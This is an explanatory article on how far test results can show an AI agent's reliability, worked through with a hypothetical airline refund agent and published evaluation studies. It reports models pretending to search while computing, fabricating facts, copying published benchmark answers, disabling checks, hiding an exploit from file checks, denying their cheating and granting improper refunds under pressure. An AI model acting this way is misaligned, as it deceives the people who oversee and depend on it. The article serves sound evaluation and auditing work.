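| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast the rate of lying about tools to within 5%, even though that rate more than tripled. Its forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search, was wrong by a factor of 21, because it predicted a sharp fall and the rate tripled.

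### How much better than hard prompts?

The best-known result compares two ways of predicting whether each kind of forbidden content would become more or less common with a new model. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.

Those percentages are 12 and 7 out of 13 cases, pooled from three releases and limited to changes by a factor of at least 1.5. The methods disagreed in five of those cases, and the simulation was right in all five. If the methods were equally good, a split of five to none in either direction would still happen about 6% of the time. Including smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The evidence favours the simulation but is limited.

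Even a test set built from difficult conversations can be too easy to reveal one kind of failure. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. No model had produced any in response to these prompts, so the prompts could not show whether the rate of extremist content rose or fell. In real use, that rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5.

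A much simpler forecast, that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one, did about as well overall. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. OpenAI emphasises the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation came closer for 8 of them. This emphasis is reasonable up to a point, since large changes matter most when a company decides whether to release a model. But a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that much for those behaviours, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

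### Rare events and tools

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The researchers suggest, but have not yet tried, sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it, as with testing more of the rare refund claims and weighting the results to match how often those claims occur.

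The sample also excludes ChatGPT's business customers, users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improvement, and conversations with attached files. If the airline applied the same filters, its sample would leave out every claim with an attached medical certificate.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause, but tool use is still hard to simulate. As in any replay, the records contain no result for a search that the old model didn't run.

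OpenAI's solution is to have another model write the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. They showed a judge model a real and a simulated version of each ending and asked which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could see the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

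That result came after eight rounds of tuning, and a later use of the method produced less convincing simulations. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated the model's work on 54,218 internal tasks, and the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, although Astra also said more often than Sol that it suspected a test. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about its own internal use, because outside customers give the model different work.

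### Auditors without private data

An outside auditor usually can't get the conversations users have with a company's AI. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT's models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to the release of their chats. They had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last answer in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in these answers with those in OpenAI's private data.

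Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent private conversations, but still useful. Across three releases, their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Some individual forecasts were much worse, and an auditor should allow for errors of around a factor of ten in either direction.

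Sheahan and Carroll also hid the models' reasoning from the grader, since outsiders rarely see it. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense because it is hard to tell from an answer alone that a model was less sure than it sounded.

WildChat's estimates are least accurate where its conversations least resemble current use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as claiming to have finished a task, than for the rest. The researchers could discover these errors only because they had the private data to check against. An auditor who used WildChat on another company's model would not know how far off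 her estimates were. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better because it consists of conversations with earlier ones.

An outside auditor of the refund agent would find this even harder, because old chats with a general assistant contain few refund claims and no booking records. She could ask the airline how many claims of each kind it receives, which is much less sensitive than the claims themselves, and use those numbers to weight canary cases she wrote herself. Her weights would be right if the airline counted honestly, but she would still be guessing what passengers send within each kind of claim.

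## What a perfect score can and cannot show statistically

Suppose the auditor does get the airline's records. She draws 50 claims at random, turns them into canary cases, and the agent passes all 50. The airline wants to announce that its agent is reliable, but the agent makes 350 wrong decisions a month and had a 41% chance of getting this score. The auditor can't know the true error rate, but she can calculate how high it could plausibly be.

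### The bound

If the agent decides a share p of claims wrongly, it gets one claim right with probability 1 − p and n claims in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the error rate at which a full pass would happen only 5% of the time:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent passes all 50 tests, the auditor can rule out error rates above 5.8% with 95% confidence, because an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. For n passes, the bound is the error rate p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

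| Passes, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong decisions a month at that rate | Chance that the refund agent passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 5,180 | 84% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1,160 | 41% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 300 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 120 | 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | practically zero |

The 50 passes are compatible with about 1,160 wrong decisions a month, and the auditor would need about 3,000 passes to show that the rate is below 0.1%. A single failure among the 50 would have raised the bound from 5.8% to 9.1%. A score of 49 out of 50 is therefore not much worse than a perfect one, and an airline has little to gain by disputing the failure.

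The 95% means that auditors who use this method will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this agent's error rate is below 5.8%, because that probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test.

Safety tests have the same limits. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts, so a model that refuses them all could still comply with up to 0.57% of similar requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that such a result is good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. For example, suppose a model complies with either 0.1% or 0.05% of requests, and the two rates are equally likely. A perfect score on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

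### What the bound assumes

The formula is correct only under four assumptions:

- The cases come from the real work. Fifty routine claims give a bound for routine claims only.
- The results are independent. According to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), engineers typically justify this by pointing out that the software resets between tasks. An agent that keeps notes from earlier claims does not reset. Results can also share a cause, as when the search tool returned the same outdated page for 41 claims.
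- The grading is correct. Anyone can see how a coin landed, but people or models have to judge a language model's work, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists disagreement and systematic bias among the risks. If the grader notices only 80% of wrong decisions, the bound for 50 passes rises from 5.8% to 7.3%. If it never notices a certain kind of mistake, no number of passes can reveal anything about that kind.
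- The agent does not change. If the airline edits the prompt after 30 passes, the auditor must start again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make this point about ordinary bug fixes. A fix can introduce a new fault, and the only apparent way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time without a failure.

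### Fifty variants of five cases

To save time, an auditor might write five cases and make ten variants of each by changing the names, dates and wording. If the agent passes them all, she will record 50 passes. But suppose one type of claim makes up a tenth of all claims, and the agent always mishandles it, however the passenger words it. The agent would have a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of passing 50 separately drawn cases, but a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing five cases with ten variants each.

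If the variants of a case always pass or fail together, the 50 passes count as only five independent passes. The upper bound on the error rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, which corresponds to about 9,000 wrong decisions a month.

In practice, variants of a case agree often but not always. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive a formula for repeated runs of the same task, and close variants behave much like repeated runs. If the auditor runs M cases N times each, the variance of the measured pass rate is

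(τ² + s²/N) / M

where τ² measures how much the chance of success differs between cases, and s² measures how much the result varies when the agent repeats a case. Suppose the agent always gets 80% of claims right and gets the other 20% right half the time. Its average is 90%, τ² is 0.04 and s² is 0.05.

| Suite | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, one run each | √((0.04 + 0.05) / 50) | 4.2 points |
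| 5 cases, ten runs each | √((0.04 + 0.005) / 5) | 9.5 points |
| 5 cases, unlimited runs | √(0.04 / 5) | 8.9 points |

Running five cases any number of times would give a less precise estimate than running 50 cases once each. Milletarì and Kundu note that more runs also can't correct an unrepresentative mix of cases.

Published safety results can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had reported. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. The report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. Readers can't put these counts straight into the formula as if they were independent cases. A reported 0% without a count is worse, because it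 may be rounded and readers can't calculate a bound from it.

### Running the same case again

Running the same claim repeatedly is a poor way to estimate the agent's overall error rate, but it is the only way to learn whether the agent decides that claim consistently. An agent that decides a claim correctly 90% of the time has a 90% chance of passing it once and a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing it five times in a row. The auditor would need to run the claim 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

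Researchers call the chance of passing all of k runs *pass^k*. For a whole suite, they calculate it for each case and then take the average. This can distinguish agents that have the same pass rate:

| Agent | Pass rate | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets every case right 90% of the time | 90% | 59% |
| Always gets nine cases in ten right and always fails the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The second agent is much easier to audit, because its failures recur and somebody can trace and fix them. With the first agent, two passengers with identical claims may get different answers, and a failure may not recur when the auditor tries to reproduce it. A similar measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try again until the code works, but it would overstate a refund agent's reliability, because the passenger gets only one decision.

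Current measurements vary a lot with the task. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 45 tasks from financial audits, running each task eight times. The grading was strict, since failing one of about ten checks meant failing the whole task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 69% of runs, but it passed all eight runs on only 44% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 66% of runs, and all eight on 31% of the tasks. If Opus 5.5 had had the same 69% chance of passing each run on every task, it would have passed all eight runs on only about 5% of them. It therefore handled some tasks very consistently and others badly.

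*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found much smaller drops for frontier models on 467 tasks that involve long chains of software requests. These models lost 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points between one run and five, while the small model GPT-5.4 mini lost 26.3.

In the broadest study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, with five runs of each. They score a task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that passed. Five passes or five failures score 1, four passes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well a model's confidence matches its results, improved only slightly over 24 months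 of releases.

An agent that fails every time scores well on this measure, so an auditor should read it alongside the pass rate. The newest model in the study came out in May 2026, and the small drops in *APIFlow-Bench* suggest the best models can now be fairly consistent on some kinds of work. Faulty tests can also make an agent look inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors in an airline benchmark had made pass^5 scores nearly 50% too low.

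Rabanser and colleagues also found that many models handled broken tools well but did worse when someone reworded the instructions. The auditor should therefore vary the wording between some of her runs, as real passengers would.

### Testing until the result is good

The bound also assumes that the auditor decided on 50 cases beforehand and reports the result whatever it is. Suppose the airline runs a fresh random suite of 50 claims every week and publishes the first perfect score. Its agent has a 41% chance of a perfect score each week, so the chance of at least one within five weeks is 1 − 0.59⁵, or 93%. The published suite would be genuine, but the 5.8% bound would not apply to it.

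Waiting for a streak has the same effect. An agent that is wrong 5.8% of the time will get 50 claims in a row right after about 330 claims, on average. Statisticians call this peeking. A researcher who keeps repeating a standard significance test as the data come in will eventually get a "significant" result even when there is no real effect.

The simplest repair is to fix the number of cases in advance and report every suite. But that is wasteful if the first ten cases already show that something is badly wrong. A better repair treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose the auditor wants to rule out an error rate of 6% or more. She starts with €1 of play money and bets against that claim on each randomly drawn case:

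- If the agent passes, she multiplies her money by 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05.
- If it fails, she multiplies her money by 0.01/0.06, or one sixth.

When the error rate is exactly 6%, she breaks even on average with each bet, because 0.94 × (0.99/0.94) + 0.06 × (0.01/0.06) = 1. If the rate is higher, she loses on average. Either way, her chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. She can therefore look at the results after every case and stop as soon as she has €20, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the error rate is below 6%.

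This takes 58 passes in a row, compared with 49 for the fixed test of the same claim. In return, she can continue after a failure, though she then needs about 35 more passes. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which uses bounds of this kind to test software, also finds that they increase the number of tests by only a small factor.

### Auditors who look for weak spots

Real auditors rarely draw every case at random. If the agent mishandles a group booking, the auditor will want to try more group bookings, and the results can no longer give a fair estimate of the average error rate. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what she can still conclude. Their procedure tests whether any sizeable group of cases falls below a required accuracy:

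1. Choose the required accuracy, the smallest group that counts, and a budget of m cases.
2. Pick the group that looks weakest so far, draw a case from it at random, and grade the result.
3. Bet against the claim that every group meets the standard. This bet gains when the agent fails.
4. From case m onwards, also bet against the claim that the search has found a failing group. This bet gains when the agent passes.
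5. Stop when either bet has multiplied its starting money by 20.

Suppose the standard is 90% and the auditor suspects that the true accuracy in some group is 70%. Each failure multiplies the money on the first bet by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. Three failures in a row would multiply it by 27, which is enough to fail the agent. On rare claims, which the refund agent gets wrong 40% of the time, she would need about 12 cases on average to fail the agent. But she would have to include groups as small as 1% of claims. Zhou and colleagues used a minimum of 5% in their experiments, which would have excluded the rare claims.

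The procedure was tested on a language model that searches clinical notes for facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems or substance use. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time, above the required 83%, but its accuracy in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The automated auditor wasn't given the categories but still learned to pick cases from the weak ones. The best version of the procedure needed fewer notes to fail the model than any other method except one that was given the weak categories at the start.

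Passing such an audit is harder to interpret than failing it. In an experiment with simulated weaknesses, auditors who followed fixed sampling plans often passed a faulty model because they didn't concentrate on its weak spot. Their statistics were correct, since the model had passed those audits. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows the whole system to be sound only as the audit budget grows, and only if the auditor's search would eventually find any failing group that exists, which a human auditor usually can't guarantee.

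### Failures that are rare and severe

Some mistakes would be serious even if they almost never happened, such as the refund agent sending one passenger's medical certificate to another. If the airline could tolerate this once in a million claims, the auditor would need about three million clean cases, or twelve and a half years of the airline's claims, to show that the agent meets the standard.

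Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

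The requirement is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one in 30 years.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem, because testing finds the common ones first and later fixes tend to improve reliability less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

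They also give a rule for someone who starts with no knowledge of a system. After it has run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running that long again without failing. For the refund agent, 50 passes would give about an even chance that it handles the next 50 claims without a mistake. The airline receives 50 claims in less than two hours.

### Adding what the auditor already knows

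An auditor always knows something about a system before testing it. She may know how similar agents performed, or that separate software blocks certain payments. Bayesian statistics lets her combine such evidence with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle, but show that most of the support for her conclusion must come from the prior evidence. After testing a system for a thousand hours, she can conclude that it will probably run for a million only if she almost believed that before the test.

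Later researchers reduced the guesswork with *conservative Bayesian inference*, which *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes. The assessor states only the beliefs she can justify, and the calculation fills in the rest in the least favourable way. Suppose she has good grounds to be 80% sure that the agent's error rate is at most 0.01%, and wants to show that it is below 0.1%. In the worst case, there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 0.01% and a 20% chance that it is just above 0.1%. After n passes, her confidence is

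0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after about 1,730 passes, compared with the 3,000 she would need from testing alone. If she were only 50% sure beforehand, she would need about 3,270, so weak evidence doesn't reduce the number of tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when test results may be correlated, a cautious assessor with weak prior evidence may even become less confident as the passes accumulate. This is because a very long series of passes can be more likely to come from a mediocre system whose runs all repeat one another than from a good system whose runs are independent.

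Proof is the most useful kind of prior evidence, where it is available. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines testing with proofs that cover part of a program. Suppose somebody proves that the airline's email software can't attach the wrong certificate except in group bookings, which make up 1% of claims. To show that the mistake affects fewer than one claim in 100,000, the auditor needs to show only that it affects fewer than one group booking in 1,000. That takes 3,000 clean group bookings instead of 300,000 clean claims. However, the proof covers a description of the software, and the real system may differ from it.

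In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still thought the basic message of their earlier work was valid. They said the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence, and rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit. They added that faster computers had made very long tests practical, which shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the grading were right. An auditor who runs three million canary claims overnight would also need to question the equipment and the grading.

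### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test. A model that gives a safe answer today may have a one in 10,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer to the same question tomorrow, and an ordinary test records both as a pass. They measure that chance and extrapolate from it:

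1. Take a sample of inputs, such as 900 requests for help with making a dangerous chemical.
2. For each input, estimate the probability p of the bad behaviour, from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many answers.
3. Convert the ten highest probabilities into scores with the formula −log(−log p).
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high.
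5. Extend the line to the number of inputs the model will receive in use.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose one claim in 100 gives the refund agent at least a 0.01% chance of sending out the wrong certificate, and one in 1,000 gives it at least a 0.1% chance. The values of −log p are 9.21 and 6.91, a fall of a quarter. On a straight line, the value falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten. The auditor would then forecast that one claim in 10,000 carries at least a 0.6% chance and one in 100,000 at least a 2% chance, possibly without ever having seen the agent make the mistake.

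In the tests of misuse, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities.

This is probably the most practical way for an auditor to forecast behavior on more inputs than her suite contains, but the forecast depends heavily on ten inputs, so an unusual sample can distort it. The method also assumes that the test inputs and the real ones come from the same source. That assumption fails when a fraudster keeps rewording a claim until the agent pays, because his attempts are not a random sample of the claims passengers made last month.

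## How systems pass tests and still fail at the job

An auditor can reduce the sampling error by testing more cases drawn from real claims, as far as her budget allows. But the agent can still pass those cases in ways that don't help the airline. The grader recorded 439 passes in the suite of 500 claims. From this result, the airline would like to conclude that the agent can decide refund claims, does the job well and can safely use the payment system.

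Kirgis and colleagues describe such conclusions as a chain of inferences, each of which can fail separately:

- From score to ability, the airline assumes that the agent passed because it can apply the refund rules. This is wrong if the agent found the answers somewhere or if the test was faulty.
- From ability to usefulness, it assumes that the agent's work would satisfy the people who depend on it. An agent might pay the right amount and write letters so confusing that passengers phone anyway.
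- From ability to safe use, it assumes that a capable agent does no damage along the way. An agent might decide a claim correctly after opening ten other passengers' medical certificates.

Pass marks alone cannot confirm any of these inferences, so Kirgis and colleagues think evaluators also have to read the logs.

### Answers the agent did not work out

Some agents pass tests by looking up the answer or exploiting the scoring. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls these *solution contamination* and *grader gaming*, and found both in its own logs. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the model must obtain a hidden string of text. GPT-5 found a published solution on the internet and submitted the string it contained. CAISI counted three such cases by GPT-5, one by OpenAI's o3 and none by the other models. On coding tests, models looked up newer versions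 of the code, switched off checks inside programs and wrote code that worked only for the tests.

CAISI found that cheating produced a successful answer in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs and 0.1% of its logs from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. METR found far more cheating on harder tasks when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents that rate as a minimum. One agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running so that a check of the files would miss it.

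These rates differ partly because the models and tasks differ, but difficulty probably matters too. CAISI cites an experiment in which researchers made common tests impossible to pass honestly. Some leading models then cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. A low cheating rate on easy tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will rarely cheat on hard ones.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five models in an AISI test of hacking skills had cheated and that most would not admit it. Newer models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

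An evaluator who detects cheating must still decide how to score it. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs and cheats in 10 of those passes. Its score is 60% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 56% (50 of 90) if they are discarded. Counting them as failures may understate the agent's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while discarding them may overstate it, because agents tend to cheat on the tasks they find hardest. The evaluator should report all the counts and state which rule they used.

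Sometimes the model gets the answers without looking for them. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. One benchmark, τ-bench Airline, tests customer service and includes a ready-made agent that shows the model worked examples before each task. Some of those examples were actual tasks from the test. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs when an AI reader found the leak in the logs, and they excluded all of that agent's results. The refund agent would have the same problem if an engineer put old canary cases into its prompt as examples.

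They also found eight cases in which web agents came across the answer to a task in a published dataset or paper. In at least two of these, the agent carried on without using it. An auditor who finds an answer in a trace must therefore check whether the agent used it.

### Faults in the test itself

The SWE-bench family of coding tests uses real bugs and feature requests from open-source software. As the research group Epoch AI explains, the model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. A program then checks whether the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and whether other tests that passed before still do.

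OpenAI found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The pass rate of frontier models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes what happened when the company audited that test too:

1. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents examined each of these several times, with access to the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the total.
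3. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. Their reviews identified 249, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the true share could be higher.

| Fault | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details that the instructions never mentioned | Lowers it, because correct solutions fail |
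| The instructions omit a requirement that nobody could reasonably guess | Lowers it |
| The instructions contradict the tests | Lowers it |
| The tests check only part of the job | Raises it, because incomplete solutions pass |

In one task, the instructions specified one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

Most of these faults lower the score, but the 80.3% pass rate must still include some broken tasks. A model with that score passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions that the tests failed to catch. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix from its training.

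The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. An auditor who relies on AI to check her test suite may therefore miss many of the faults that make an agent look better than it is.

Faults in a test can also change which model appears best. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a grader that accepted "$5" but rejected "$5.00". In another example, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest place to second after the test was revised.

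A low score can have causes outside the test questions too. Kirgis and colleagues report that AISI had been underestimating some models' hacking skills because the models refused tasks or stopped working on them, which the grader recorded as failures. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025), AISI also points out that a pass rate doesn't show how much better an agent could do with more engineering. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score makes a system look safer.

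### Patches that maintainers would reject

A sound test may still check less than the job requires. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked four *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 patches by five AI models. The automated tests had passed 265 of these and failed the other 31. The researchers used the failed patches to check whether the tests rejected good work, and found that this was rare. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

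The reviewers also assessed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had originally accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree or change their minds, so expecting a model to reach 100% would be unfair. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged into the project. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. The human baseline reduced this gap by almost a third, from 35 points. But the baseline is fairly uncertain, because 68% of 47 patches has a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted could therefore have an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%, and the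 study's published margins don't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so the test results had overstated the model's ability. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, which made them less useful to maintainers.

These results don't establish what current models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments. Whitfill and colleagues think better instructions could solve many of the problems.

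An auditor could use the same design to test the refund agent. She could mix the agent's letters with letters written by the airline's staff, remove the signatures, and ask experienced employees which ones they would send. If they approved 80% of the staff's letters and 60% of the agent's, the agent's adjusted score would be 75%.

### What the airline score left out

Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models on τ-bench Airline, a test in which an AI model plays a passenger and the agent must answer the passenger, look things up in a database and follow a policy document. They first looked for tasks that almost every model failed and tasks on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Both patterns suggest that something is wrong with the task.

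They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy. Some required the agent to cancel a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel.
- In eight, the instructions to the simulated passenger were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the grader was faulty. One tool for upgrading a seat changed the price but not the cabin.

Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 (the share of tasks a model passes in all five attempts) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that the models had consistently passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks, since the average of 1.6% and 40.0% is 20.8%.

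The corrected score may be somewhat too high. The written procedure for finding faults covered only runs the grader marked as failures, so it could reveal tasks that were unfairly hard but not tasks that were too easy to pass.

The logs also showed that some models gave in to pressure from passengers more often than others, which neither score measured. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated passenger pressed the agent to break the policy. The researchers used an AI reader to count how often each model granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo did so about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 13 tasks. The difference would still matter to an airline choosing between the two, since real passengers would soon learn which arguments work.

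The ordinary score does not distinguish harmless failures from expensive ones. Kapoor and colleagues found that one agent on the same benchmark refunded $200 instead of $100, and another charged $2,010 to the wrong card for a passenger with a $1,000 budget. An agent that declined to help would have scored no better than these two.

An agent can also cause damage while reaching the correct outcome. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under written policies. Nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved a policy violation. A grader that checked only whether the agent finished the task would have passed all of them.

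### The case for scoring outcomes

Outcome scores have advantages. A program can check a ledger in a fraction of a second, every agent faces the same standard, and an airline can't easily dispute that a refund never arrived. Some people also argue that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, where the shortcut may not exist. This is convincing when an agent copies a published answer, since no website lists the correct decisions on next week's claims, but less so when the shortcut would also work in the job. For example, the refund agent may simply be doing good work if it finds an earlier decision on an almost identical claim and follows it.

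Reading logs also produces errors. Kirgis and colleagues compared their list of faulty airline tasks with one from a team at Amazon, and the lists agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, but only 23 of them were on the researchers' list of 25. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of their AI reader's flags by hand and found that between 87% and 100% were correct, depending on the question, but they didn't measure how many cases the reader missed. An operator could also reasonably object that an auditor who reads enough logs will always find something to criticise.

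Critics also suggest spending the money on more test runs instead of on reading logs. Kirgis and colleagues think reading logs is cheaper and more informative. Which is better depends on the source of the error. More runs reduce the effect of chance but repeat any fault in the test, so an auditor who has already run hundreds of cases will usually learn more from the logs.

An auditor can keep most of the advantages of outcome scores by writing down, before she opens any traces, what would invalidate a pass or excuse a failure. She should then publish the original score beside the corrected one, so that readers who disagree with her judgements still have a score that doesn't rely on those judgements.

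### Reading a sample of the passes

Most people investigating a test result start with the failures. CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts for cheating, which means reading successful runs too. A random sample of successful runs could reveal each of the problems above, if the auditor knows what to look for.

| Problem | What to look for in the trace of a pass |
|---|---|
| The agent found the answer | A page or file that contained the answer, and signs that the agent used it |
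| The agent exploited the scoring | Commands that read or changed the tests or the grader |
| Test cases leaked into the prompt | Examples in the prompt that match cases in the suite |
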